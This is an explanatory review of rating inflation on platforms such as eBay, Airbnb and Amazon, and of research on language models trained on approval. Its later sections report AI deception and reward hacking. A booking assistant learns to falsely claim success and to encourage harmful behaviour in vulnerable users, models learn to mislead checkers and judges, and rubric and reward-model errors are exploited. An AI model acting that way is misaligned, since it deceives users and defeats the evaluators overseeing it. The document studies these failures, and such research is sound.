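In March 2015 the platform announced that it would use the private scores to calculate a new public score for each worker, which let Filippas and colleagues test the model. To protect employers, it updated the public score only after five new ratings, so a worker usually couldn't tell who had given which. If employers had been generous in public only because they feared retaliation, they should have kept giving candid private scores, but if they disliked harming workers, those scores should have begun to rise.

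The private scores began to rise immediately after the change, while the tone of the written comments stayed nearly the same. The gap between the private scores and the scores predicted from the comments grew by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. In the researchers' preferred analysis, which compares each employer's ratings before and after the change, the gap grew by 0.067 points immediately and by another 0.011 points each month.

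The effect is modest, about 0.2 points after a year. The 2019 version projected that the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years if the pace held, but inflation slows over time in the researchers' own model. The platform also made the change for everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, only the comments.

Filippas and colleagues conclude that guilt is much of the reason employers are reluctant to give bad scores. They acknowledge that scores may also have risen because workers started telling employers how much the private score now mattered. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. The experiment shows that scores rise once they have consequences, even when workers can't trace a score to the employer who gave it. It is less clear how much of the rise came from employers'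 guilt and how much from workers' persuasion.

Wine ratings also cast doubt on guilt as an explanation for rising ratings. The model predicts less inflation where people rate products, since a product has no feelings and one low score hardly affects its producer. *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market* (Janssen and Ribar, 2025) examines more than five million English-language reviews on Vivino, a wine-rating site. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the rating predicted from the review text stayed at about 3.8. Reviewers with large followings raised their scores slightly more than others did, though they might have been expected to protect their credibility.

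The wine sample includes at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine, so it has few early reviews of popular wines, which tend to score higher. Some of the rise in ratings may reflect the growing share of popular wines. Still, the flat text scores suggest that standards can drift even when a low rating would hurt nobody in particular. Wine ratings also rose much less than ratings in the labour market, as the model would predict.

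### Retaliation and simultaneous reveal

On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other openly, so a buyer who complained risked a complaint in return. In *Engineering cooperation*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels summarise their earlier study of this system. About 70% of traders left feedback. If each side had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of trades (0.7 × 0.7), but both did in 64%.

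Reciprocity is a natural explanation, although a memorable deal could also prompt both sides to write. Reciprocity does no harm when traders thank each other for good service, but it distorts scores when an unhappy buyer stays quiet, or gives praise, to avoid a bad rating from the seller. Bolton and colleagues compare this to experiments on cooperation, in which people punish cheats at their own expense, but less effectively when the cheats can retaliate. In *Engineering Trust* (2012), the same three researchers used laboratory experiments to test changes to how feedback flows through a market. They found that managing reciprocity in this way can make reputations more accurate and trade more efficient.

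eBay made a change of its own in 2008, when it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) measured the result with a separate set of ratings that eBay published only as moving averages, so sellers couldn't trace them to a buyer before or after the change. Buyers became more satisfied. Sellers with poor ratings improved, though they remained worse than the rest. Here protecting the raters seems to have changed how sellers behaved as well as what buyers wrote.

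Airbnb tested a gentler remedy in a large randomised experiment, which Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) report in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*. In the control group, each review appeared as soon as it was submitted. In the treatment group, Airbnb hid reviews until both the guest and the host had written one. Guests and hosts in the treatment group retaliated less and returned fewer compliments, and ratings fell. More of them also wrote reviews, partly out of curiosity about what the other side had written.

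Simultaneous reveal made raters only slightly more candid. Filippas and colleagues note that it reduced the percentage of five-star ratings by 1.2%. It also did not reduce adverse selection, in which buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones keep choosing some of the bad. The main labour market had used simultaneous reveal from the start, and its ratings inflated anyway. Hiding ratings removes the opportunity to retaliate, but a guest who liked the host, or who doesn't want to damage the host's income, still has the same reason to be kind. Anonymity may therefore do much more to prevent deliberate trades of good scores, which fail when neither side can check what the other gave, than to prevent ratings inflated by sympathy.

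### Complaints that nobody makes

Unhappy customers can also leave no rating. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015), a study of eBay, drew attention to how much this matters. The usual percentage of positive feedback leaves out every buyer who didn't rate the seller. Suppose two sellers each make 1,000 sales. One receives 594 positive ratings and 6 negative ones, and the other receives 396 and 4. Both have 99% positive feedback. If disappointed buyers often leave no rating, the second seller is probably worse. Dividing positive ratings by all sales gives the first seller 59% and the second 40%.

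Private feedback in the labour market supports the idea that missing public feedback often indicates a bad experience. In the 2017 paper, Filippas and colleagues found that employers who gave bad private feedback were far more likely to leave no public feedback. According to Bolton and colleagues, traders with a mildly bad experience are less likely to report it, perhaps because they are unsure who was at fault, while deeper dissatisfaction may be a major motive for writing a negative review. This helps explain why scores cluster at the two extremes.

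Paying guests to write reviews recovers some of the criticism that would otherwise go unwritten, but doesn't necessarily help buyers. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports another randomised experiment on Airbnb, in which guests received a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. The coupons led to more reviews, which were more negative on average. They also affected the kinds of bookings made, but the number of nights sold did not change and measures of the quality of stays did not improve. A more accurate score is useful only if it changes someone's decision, and an extra review on a single listing apparently seldom did.

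### Ratings for sale

Sympathy and silence distort the ratings of real customers, and sellers can also buy ratings. The older studies that Filippas and colleagues review had to infer this from patterns in the data. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers can post reviews, and on TripAdvisor, where anyone can. Luca and Zervas studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had flagged as suspicious. Such reviews had become more common over time, and restaurants used them to promote themselves and to hurt competitors.

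He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, directly observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and then received a refund from the seller. The products' ratings and sales rose, but after the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. This suggests that many of the sellers were using the reviews to sell poor products rather than to help good ones get noticed.

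Requiring a purchase before a review doesn't prevent this kind of fraud, since Amazon's fake reviewers were also buyers. Filippas and colleagues argue that such fraud isn't possible in the labour market they studied, because only an employer who has completed a contract can rate a worker, and larger contracts count for more. But requiring a purchase only makes a false rating more expensive. The seller must pay the platform's fees and perhaps give away the product, and will do so if they expect enough extra sales.

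This kind of inflation can hurt honest newcomers most. In the theoretical model in *Harvesting Ratings*, firms' efforts to gather good ratings make those ratings so uninformative that buyers hesitate to try even a well-rated new seller. High-quality firms may then stay out of the market because they cannot prove their quality.

### What an inflated rating still reveals

Rising ratings make scores less informative because the scale ends at five stars. Once good and excellent workers both have five stars, no statistical correction can separate them. Without the five-star limit, if every rater added half a star, buyers could subtract it. Filippas and colleagues report that scores in the labour market they studied became less informative over time.

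Public ratings were still informative after most of the inflation had happened. Among employers who gave more than 4.75 stars, about 5% had privately said that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, compared with 57% of those who gave 4.75 or less. An experienced employer who treats a score of 4.75 or less as a warning will therefore be right more often than not. Top scores are much less useful for judging which of two workers is better, and a newcomer who takes four stars as praise will misread the scale.

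Ratings on Uber likewise contain information despite being almost uniformly high. Janssen and Ribar cite a study by Athey, Castillo and Chandar that used data from drivers' trips to measure sudden braking and acceleration. Passengers preferred smoother rides and gave higher ratings to drivers who provided them. Trade can also depend on some feedback system, even a flawed one. In trading experiments by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), sellers' own trustworthiness was not enough to sustain trade without feedback.

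In the 2019 version, Filippas and colleagues wrote that reputation systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". In the 2020 draft, they wrote only that these systems become less informative in the long run, which fits the evidence better.

All of these studies compare ratings with raters' satisfaction, which does not reflect lies that customers never discover. The gap between ratings and honest conduct could therefore be larger than the measured inflation, and private or anonymous scores would not reduce the part caused by undiscovered lies.

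### Replacing the human rater

An AI agent that rates its suppliers may feel no guilt about giving a bad score. If so, *c* is zero unless the harm to the supplier affects the agent in some other way, and any positive benefit from telling the truth (*b*) is enough to keep the agent honest. But *b* may also be zero. People value honesty for its own sake or enjoy being known as reliable reviewers, whereas an agent will report bad work only if its training or instructions give it a reason to. If *b* and *c* are both zero, the model of Filippas and colleagues gives no reason to expect either honest or inflated ratings.

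An agent that gives a low rating can face retaliation even if no feelings are involved. A supplier's agent might refuse later orders from a harsh critic, or give it a bad score in return. Simultaneous reveal and anonymity address this kind of pressure, so they could work better among agents than they did among Airbnb's guests and hosts, provided that sympathy doesn't affect the agents' ratings. Experiments on language models are needed to establish whether they also go easy on a ratee whom a low score would harm.

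An agent might also inflate the scores it gives by imitating human reviewers. In recent human reviews, five stars often means that nothing went wrong, and a language model trained on them may use the scale the same way. The wine ratings suggest that scores can drift upward even when raters aren't trying to protect anyone from the harm of a low rating.

Missing reviews should be easier to fix when the buyers are agents. People tend not to spend time reviewing mildly disappointing orders, but an operator can require its agents to rate every order. Agents also make ratings easier to fake, since a seller with a thousand software customers of its own doesn't need to recruit reviewers on Facebook.

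## Experiments that train models on approval

Marketplace data cannot show how a seller would have behaved without ratings. With a language model, an experimenter can train one copy on approval, leave another without that training, and check whether the copy that raters prefer is any more honest.

### Early evidence

The modern method of learning from human comparisons goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between short clips of the agents' behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours. In one task, however, a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that adding thick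 white lines to the scene solved this problem by making depth easier to judge. The fix was simple because the researchers knew the raters lacked one piece of information, depth.

One weakness of training chatbots on approval may be that raters like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For each request, a language model wrote many answers and the experimenters kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers, which optimises harder for the score, increased some kinds of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistakes, but the effects were mixed overall. A variant designed to avoid sycophancy consistently selected less sycophantic answers, so the original reward model had passed over better ones. People also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with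 a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

Later work suggests that the pressure to agree is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public collections of human preferences and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. In the model of honest and pleasing effort, *b* measured how strongly raters respond to pleasing. These results suggest that *b* varies with the claim, the topic and the instructions given to annotators, so raters can strongly reward flattery on particular questions even when the average effect is modest.

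### More convincing without being more correct

Sycophancy works on people who already have an opinion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on approval also makes a model better at convincing people who are trying to find the right answer. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They paid 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to check the programs, with ten minutes per program. The checkers earned more when they judged correctly.

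Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With a reward model built for the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, a setup that imitated how people check code. After training, some of its wrong programs also passed every test the checkers wrote themselves. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

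The result is now less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen maintains that the setup was realistic, according to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong.

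Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, according to their post for ICLR, the conference that published the original paper. If they are right about the bugs, the experiment still illustrates what a badly flawed reward can do, but it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

### Manipulating only the users who reward it

A model has little information about the individual paid checkers who rate it, so it has to learn behaviour that most of them approve of. Users reveal much more about themselves during a conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to exploit this. The researchers repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language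 models.

In one task the assistant tried to book travel, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, gave better ratings if the assistant encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

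People seeking help would probably not all reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The model still learned to recognise those users from cues in their background information and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while giving appropriate advice to the other 98%. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse after this training. Someone checking the average rating or a random sample of a few dozen conversations could easily miss the problem too.

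Two remedies had limited success. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data made little difference in the therapy-like conversations, even when up to 75% of the data were such examples, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to catch this behaviour.

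Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users in their experiments to reward bad conduct. The experiments therefore show how readily a model finds and exploits such users, but not how many exist. The concern extends beyond simulations, as OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users.

### Competing for an audience

A test is more demanding if its raters have no special liking for harmful answers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for simulated audiences that chose whichever message they preferred. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive while staying faithful to the product description, biography or article.

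For each source text, a model wrote two messages. An audience of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both messages and chose one. Each persona had a short biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In text feedback, it also learned to predict each persona's comments.

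They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,024 source texts per task and tested them on another 1,024. Each trained model competed against its untrained version for the audience's choice, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. GPT-4o separately checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results in percent.

| Task and measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
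|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: contests won | 50.0 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: contests won | 50.0 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
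| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons with an untrained model. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where text feedback raised disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 189%. In one case, a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. Under the same training, disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the audience liked the posts more.

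In their abstract, El and Zou pair some of the paper's best-known figures with results from different experiments. They report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the increase in sales came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and the rise in deception came from text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained Qwen only 2.4 points. The abstract's social media figures come from the same experiment.

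The percentage increases also make small changes look large. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, but that is an increase from about nine pitches to fifteen out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The change in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much less likely to be chance. El and Zou graded the messages three times and averaged the results, which reduces grading errors but does not show how much the outcome would vary if they repeated the training. Most of the changes go in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than most of the individual changes, although they are not independent because the two training methods share a starting model and test texts.

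Several of the measures correspond only loosely to dishonesty. The disinformation check flags any number missing from the source text, so it counts a true statistic from elsewhere and misses a false claim without numbers. The populism check flags phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which an honest candidate might use. The sales check is closest to the case of the pyjama merchant. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

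Training on text feedback raised Llama's win rate in sales by 59 contests per 1,000, but misrepresentation increased by only about 3 pitches per 1,000. Unless the grader missed a great many false claims, most of the gain must have come from other changes that made the pitches more persuasive. The additional deception seems to have been largely a by-product of training on approval, and a seller might be able to remove it without losing many sales.

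El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The models again became more persuasive. Averaged over both models and training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement on social media fell by 6%. Disinformation on social media rose from 2.70% to 4.79% for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three cases. The effect on honesty therefore depends on the audience, even when the same model simulates both audiences.

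A further experiment tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Each participant made about two dozen choices, so the sample is less informative than 925 separate people would be. The result still shows that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, but not whether they would have rejected the pitches that contained false claims if they had been able to check them.

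El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI's system blocked the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Rewards that did not increase lying

A trained model that adds "silicone" to a listing may have guessed or picked up a habit of naming materials. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a test that separates lies from ignorance. A model plays a customer-service agent at a company that would profit from denying a customer something, such as a cash refund. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The test measures lying only when the model answered that question correctly and the customer is in the right.

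Even without extra training, models differed widely in how often they lied. When the instructions described the company's interest but did not mention lying, GPT-5.5 never lied in these cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of them. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models El and Zou used, with several kinds of reward. Some rewards favoured conversations that ended as the company wanted, and others favoured conversations in which GPT-5.1, acting as the rater, had detected a lie. They also trained versions to favour the outcome the customer was owed.

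| What training rewarded | Method | Lying before | Lying after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's preferred outcome | Imitating the best conversations | 51% | 52% | −8 to +9 |
| Company's preferred outcome | Comparing better and worse conversations | 51% | 50% | −8 to +8 |
| Company's preferred outcome | Scoring new conversations during training | 51% | 53% | −6 to +10 |
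| Lies | Imitating the best conversations | 47% | 52% | −4 to +13 |
| Lies | Comparing better and worse conversations | 47% | 55% | −1 to +15 |
| Outcome owed to the customer | Imitating the best conversations | 51% | 40% | −18 to −3 |

None of the rewards for dishonest results clearly increased lying, while one of the rewards for giving customers what they were owed clearly reduced it. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, showed changes in the same directions, but the test was too small to draw conclusions.

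These results conflict less with those of El and Zou than they first appear to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, most harmful content rose by less than two percentage points, which would be too small to detect in an experiment with margins of error of about eight points either way. The Llama model was also already lying about half the time when it had a motive. Only 10% of its conversations initially ended as the company wanted, which left few successful examples to learn from, whereas 49% ended with the customer getting what they were owed. This difference may partly explain why honesty was easier to teach.

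The rewards also differed from ratings. Each conversation included a simulated customer, but its satisfaction did not affect the training. If customers had rated the agent, its score might have fallen when they detected a lie and risen when they believed one. The experiment does show that rewarding a dishonest result need not make a model lie noticeably more, at least with small amounts of training.

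Training sometimes changed how often the agent's lies succeeded. In conversations where the agent had no motive to lie, its success rate at lying rose from 41% to 77% after it imitated conversations in which the model rater had found lies. The rate rose almost as much, to 76%, after the agent imitated conversations in which the rater had found none. The cause is therefore probably something both kinds of training share, such as more practice at customer service, rather than the reward for lying.

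### Agents rewarded for agreeing with one another

In the experiments so far, one model writes and others judge. In a market where agents rate one another, each agent does both. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, studied a simple version of this situation, in which up to 1,000 agents learned how to answer a yes-or-no question. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. Some received a noisy clue to the answer, and all could see their neighbours' previous guesses. At each of 20 steps, an agent could guess yes, guess no or stay silent. Its reward was

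$$r = \alpha T + (1-\alpha)\,C$$

where *T* rewards accuracy and *C* rewards agreement with neighbours. A correct guess gives *T* = 0.1 and a wrong one gives −0.2. *C* is an average over the agent's neighbours, with 0.1 for each one whose guess it matches and −0.2 for each one it fails to match. Silence scores zero on both. The weight α runs from 0, when only agreement counts, to 1, when only accuracy counts.

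Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the answer is yes, but all its neighbours are about to guess no. If it guesses yes, its expected accuracy score is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.07, and its agreement score is −0.2. If it guesses no, the scores are −0.17 and 0.1. With α = 0.2, the honest guess scores −0.146 in total and the dishonest one scores 0.046, so the agent does best to agree with its neighbours. With α between about 0.37 and 0.74, it does best to stay silent. It does best to say what it believes only when α is above about 0.74.

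The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. To measure dishonesty, Seier and colleagues trained a separate component to estimate, from each agent's internal state, which answer the agent had reason to believe. They then counted the guesses that contradicted this estimate. As the weight on agreement grew, more agents guessed against their own evidence. In a network copied from 1,000 users of the social media site Bluesky, accuracy dropped sharply once α fell below about 0.3. No agent was trying to spread false information, and all had the same incentives.

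Conformity did less harm in a network based on 37 members of the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. For part of each round, it increased the number of correct guesses, because it encouraged uncertain agents to guess when they would otherwise have stayed silent. In the larger networks, agents that had no clue also guessed at once, and Seier and colleagues suggest that their guesses drowned out those of better-informed agents.

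In an online explanation of the work, Seier and colleagues show that, without any safeguard, agents rewarded only for agreement found an even simpler solution, which was to give the same answer from the first step, before any agent had shared evidence. To prevent this, the researchers randomly swapped the labels "yes" and "no" for each agent, so that no fixed answer could serve as a convention. A market in which every agent gives every other agent five stars would be a similar convention, but its operator could not use the same remedy, because swapping the labels on good and bad ratings would make the ratings useless.

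The agents in this simulation never rate one another, so their agreement is only a stand-in for approval. *PROVE* (2026) comes closer to peer rating, with language models that give verdicts of "accept" or "reject". As the models learned from feedback in their context, without any change to their parameters, they drifted towards accepting without evidence, which was the response that earned the highest reward.

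The drift happened through the notes that agents wrote to themselves. An agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting 63.8% of the time after a note that relaxed its standards, compared with 11.4% after other notes. A penalty for harmful outcomes could in principle prevent this, but the model succeeded at its task 87% of the time, so bad outcomes were too rare for a small penalty to matter. According to *PROVE*, the penalty would need a weight of about 11, and the required weight grows without limit as agents become more competent and careless approval becomes more rewarding.

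### What simulated raters can show

Simulated raters let researchers run experiments that would be unethical with real people, such as allowing a model to learn to encourage drug use. If a model learns to mislead simulated raters despite instructions to be truthful, developers cannot rely on such instructions alone. How often this would happen with human raters depends on how closely their weaknesses match those of the simulated raters.

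Unlike many real buyers, the simulated buyers in El and Zou's experiment had no chance to discover that they had been misled. They read two pitches and chose one, but they received no product, made no complaints and never bought from the same seller again. Under the earlier theory of reputation, honesty therefore brought no future sales. That is realistic for a false claim of organic cotton, but not for pyjamas that are the wrong size. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. Collecting ratings after buyers have used the product might also help, though only with faults that they eventually notice.

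Another difference is that a single model often plays the whole audience. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 of El and Zou's personas, so any quirk in its judgments could affect every vote. Twenty people with different backgrounds would be less likely to share one weakness. El and Zou point out that a simulated audience may favour messages simply because they match its own style. Heavy training could also end up exploiting errors in the model's judgments that no human shares, as happens with reward models. The comparison with human shoppers suggests that this was not the main effect in the sales task, but El and Zou ran no such check for elections or social media.

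These objections are much weaker when the real buyer is also an AI agent. El and Zou argue that training against a simulated customer then accurately reflects the market rather than just approximating it. A seller could buy access to the same model its customers use to shop and test thousands of listings on it before publishing one. The argument depends on the seller knowing which model the buyer uses, or on different models sharing the same weaknesses.

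## Experiments on the weaknesses of model raters

A seller can test its listings on the same model that a buyer uses to shop, but this helps only if the model makes mistakes that the seller can reproduce. Some mistakes are random, such as giving the same listing a 6 one day and an 8 the next. Others are systematic, such as overrating every listing that has a certain feature.

Suppose an agent writes many answers and a model rater picks the one it scores highest. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. One rater makes random errors that also have a standard deviation of 1. A second rater scores 99 in 100 answers exactly right, but gives the remaining one a 10 because of a feature it has, although its true quality is only 2. The table shows the average score and true quality of the answer that each rater picks.

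| Answers to choose from | Random errors: score | Random errors: quality | Systematic error: score | Systematic error: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

With ten answers to choose from, the raters do equally well. With a thousand, the first still picks a good answer, though not as good as its score implies, while the second almost always picks a bad one. An ordinary accuracy test would wrongly favour the second rater, because its scores for randomly chosen answers are off by only 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.8 for the first.

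Scoring the winner again would correct the random errors, since the new score would average 7.3, but the bad answer, which has the overrated feature, would get another 10. The difference matters even more in training, because an agent can't learn to get lucky scores but can learn to put the overrated feature in every answer.

### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of this effect. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, optimised a language model against each small one, and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

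They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The true score *R*, relative to its starting level, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula applies to picking the best-scored of *n* answers, and the second to reinforcement learning. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means that the reward model's errors cancel the gain sooner. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score under the first formula peaks when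 *n* is about 150. A developer who sees only the small model's score would not notice the peak, because that score is still rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also showed that random errors alone could not produce the fall, because if quality and errors follow independent bell curves, true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. They blame the fall mainly on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

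Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. The usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting point acted like stopping training early and did not raise the peak, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the effect of collecting more preferences.

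### Training against written rubrics

Developers now often replace the reward model with a general-purpose language model that marks answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. They compared their two raters with a panel of three frontier models that was not used in training. The weaker rater, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

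At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the rater newly judged the answers to have met, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker rater, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weaker rater improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger rater was still improving when training ended.

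The model exploited the rater's mistakes, which included giving credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the specific claim required. The stronger rater made about one seventh as many mistakes, with nearly the same proportion of each kind. Better raters therefore seem to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

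A more accurate rater does not help if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger rater, the panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

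About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for being correct or avoiding faults. It is easy to list what a good answer should contain, but very hard to list every way an answer could mislead. A rubric for pyjama listings might award points for stating the fabric, the certification and the washing instructions, and a merchant could earn them all by inventing the details. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation between the rubrics' imbalance and the loss of quality. They also trained only one model in each configuration, and their panel may also miss some faults.

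They found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. It measures how likely the model is to give the same answers without the rubric as it writes when it can see the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weaker rater's score kept rising to the end. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that fixed templates are rewarded less. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how such problems begin by planting known biases in a model rater and then training against it.

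### A small model that deceived larger ones

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not apply to models that can actively manipulate a reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They repeated the 2022 design with GPT-OSS-120B as the stand-in for the truth, and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores. Some judges scored an answer immediately, while others reasoned about it first.

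On a fixed set of test answers, the two kinds of judge differed little after this training, but they had very different effects when Liu and colleagues used them to train other models. Training against judges that scored immediately produced the familiar rise and fall. Training against reasoning judges produced models that GPT-OSS-120B rated very highly, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the models had learned a systematic way to deceive judges. One of these models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also deceived GPT-4.1, the usual judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

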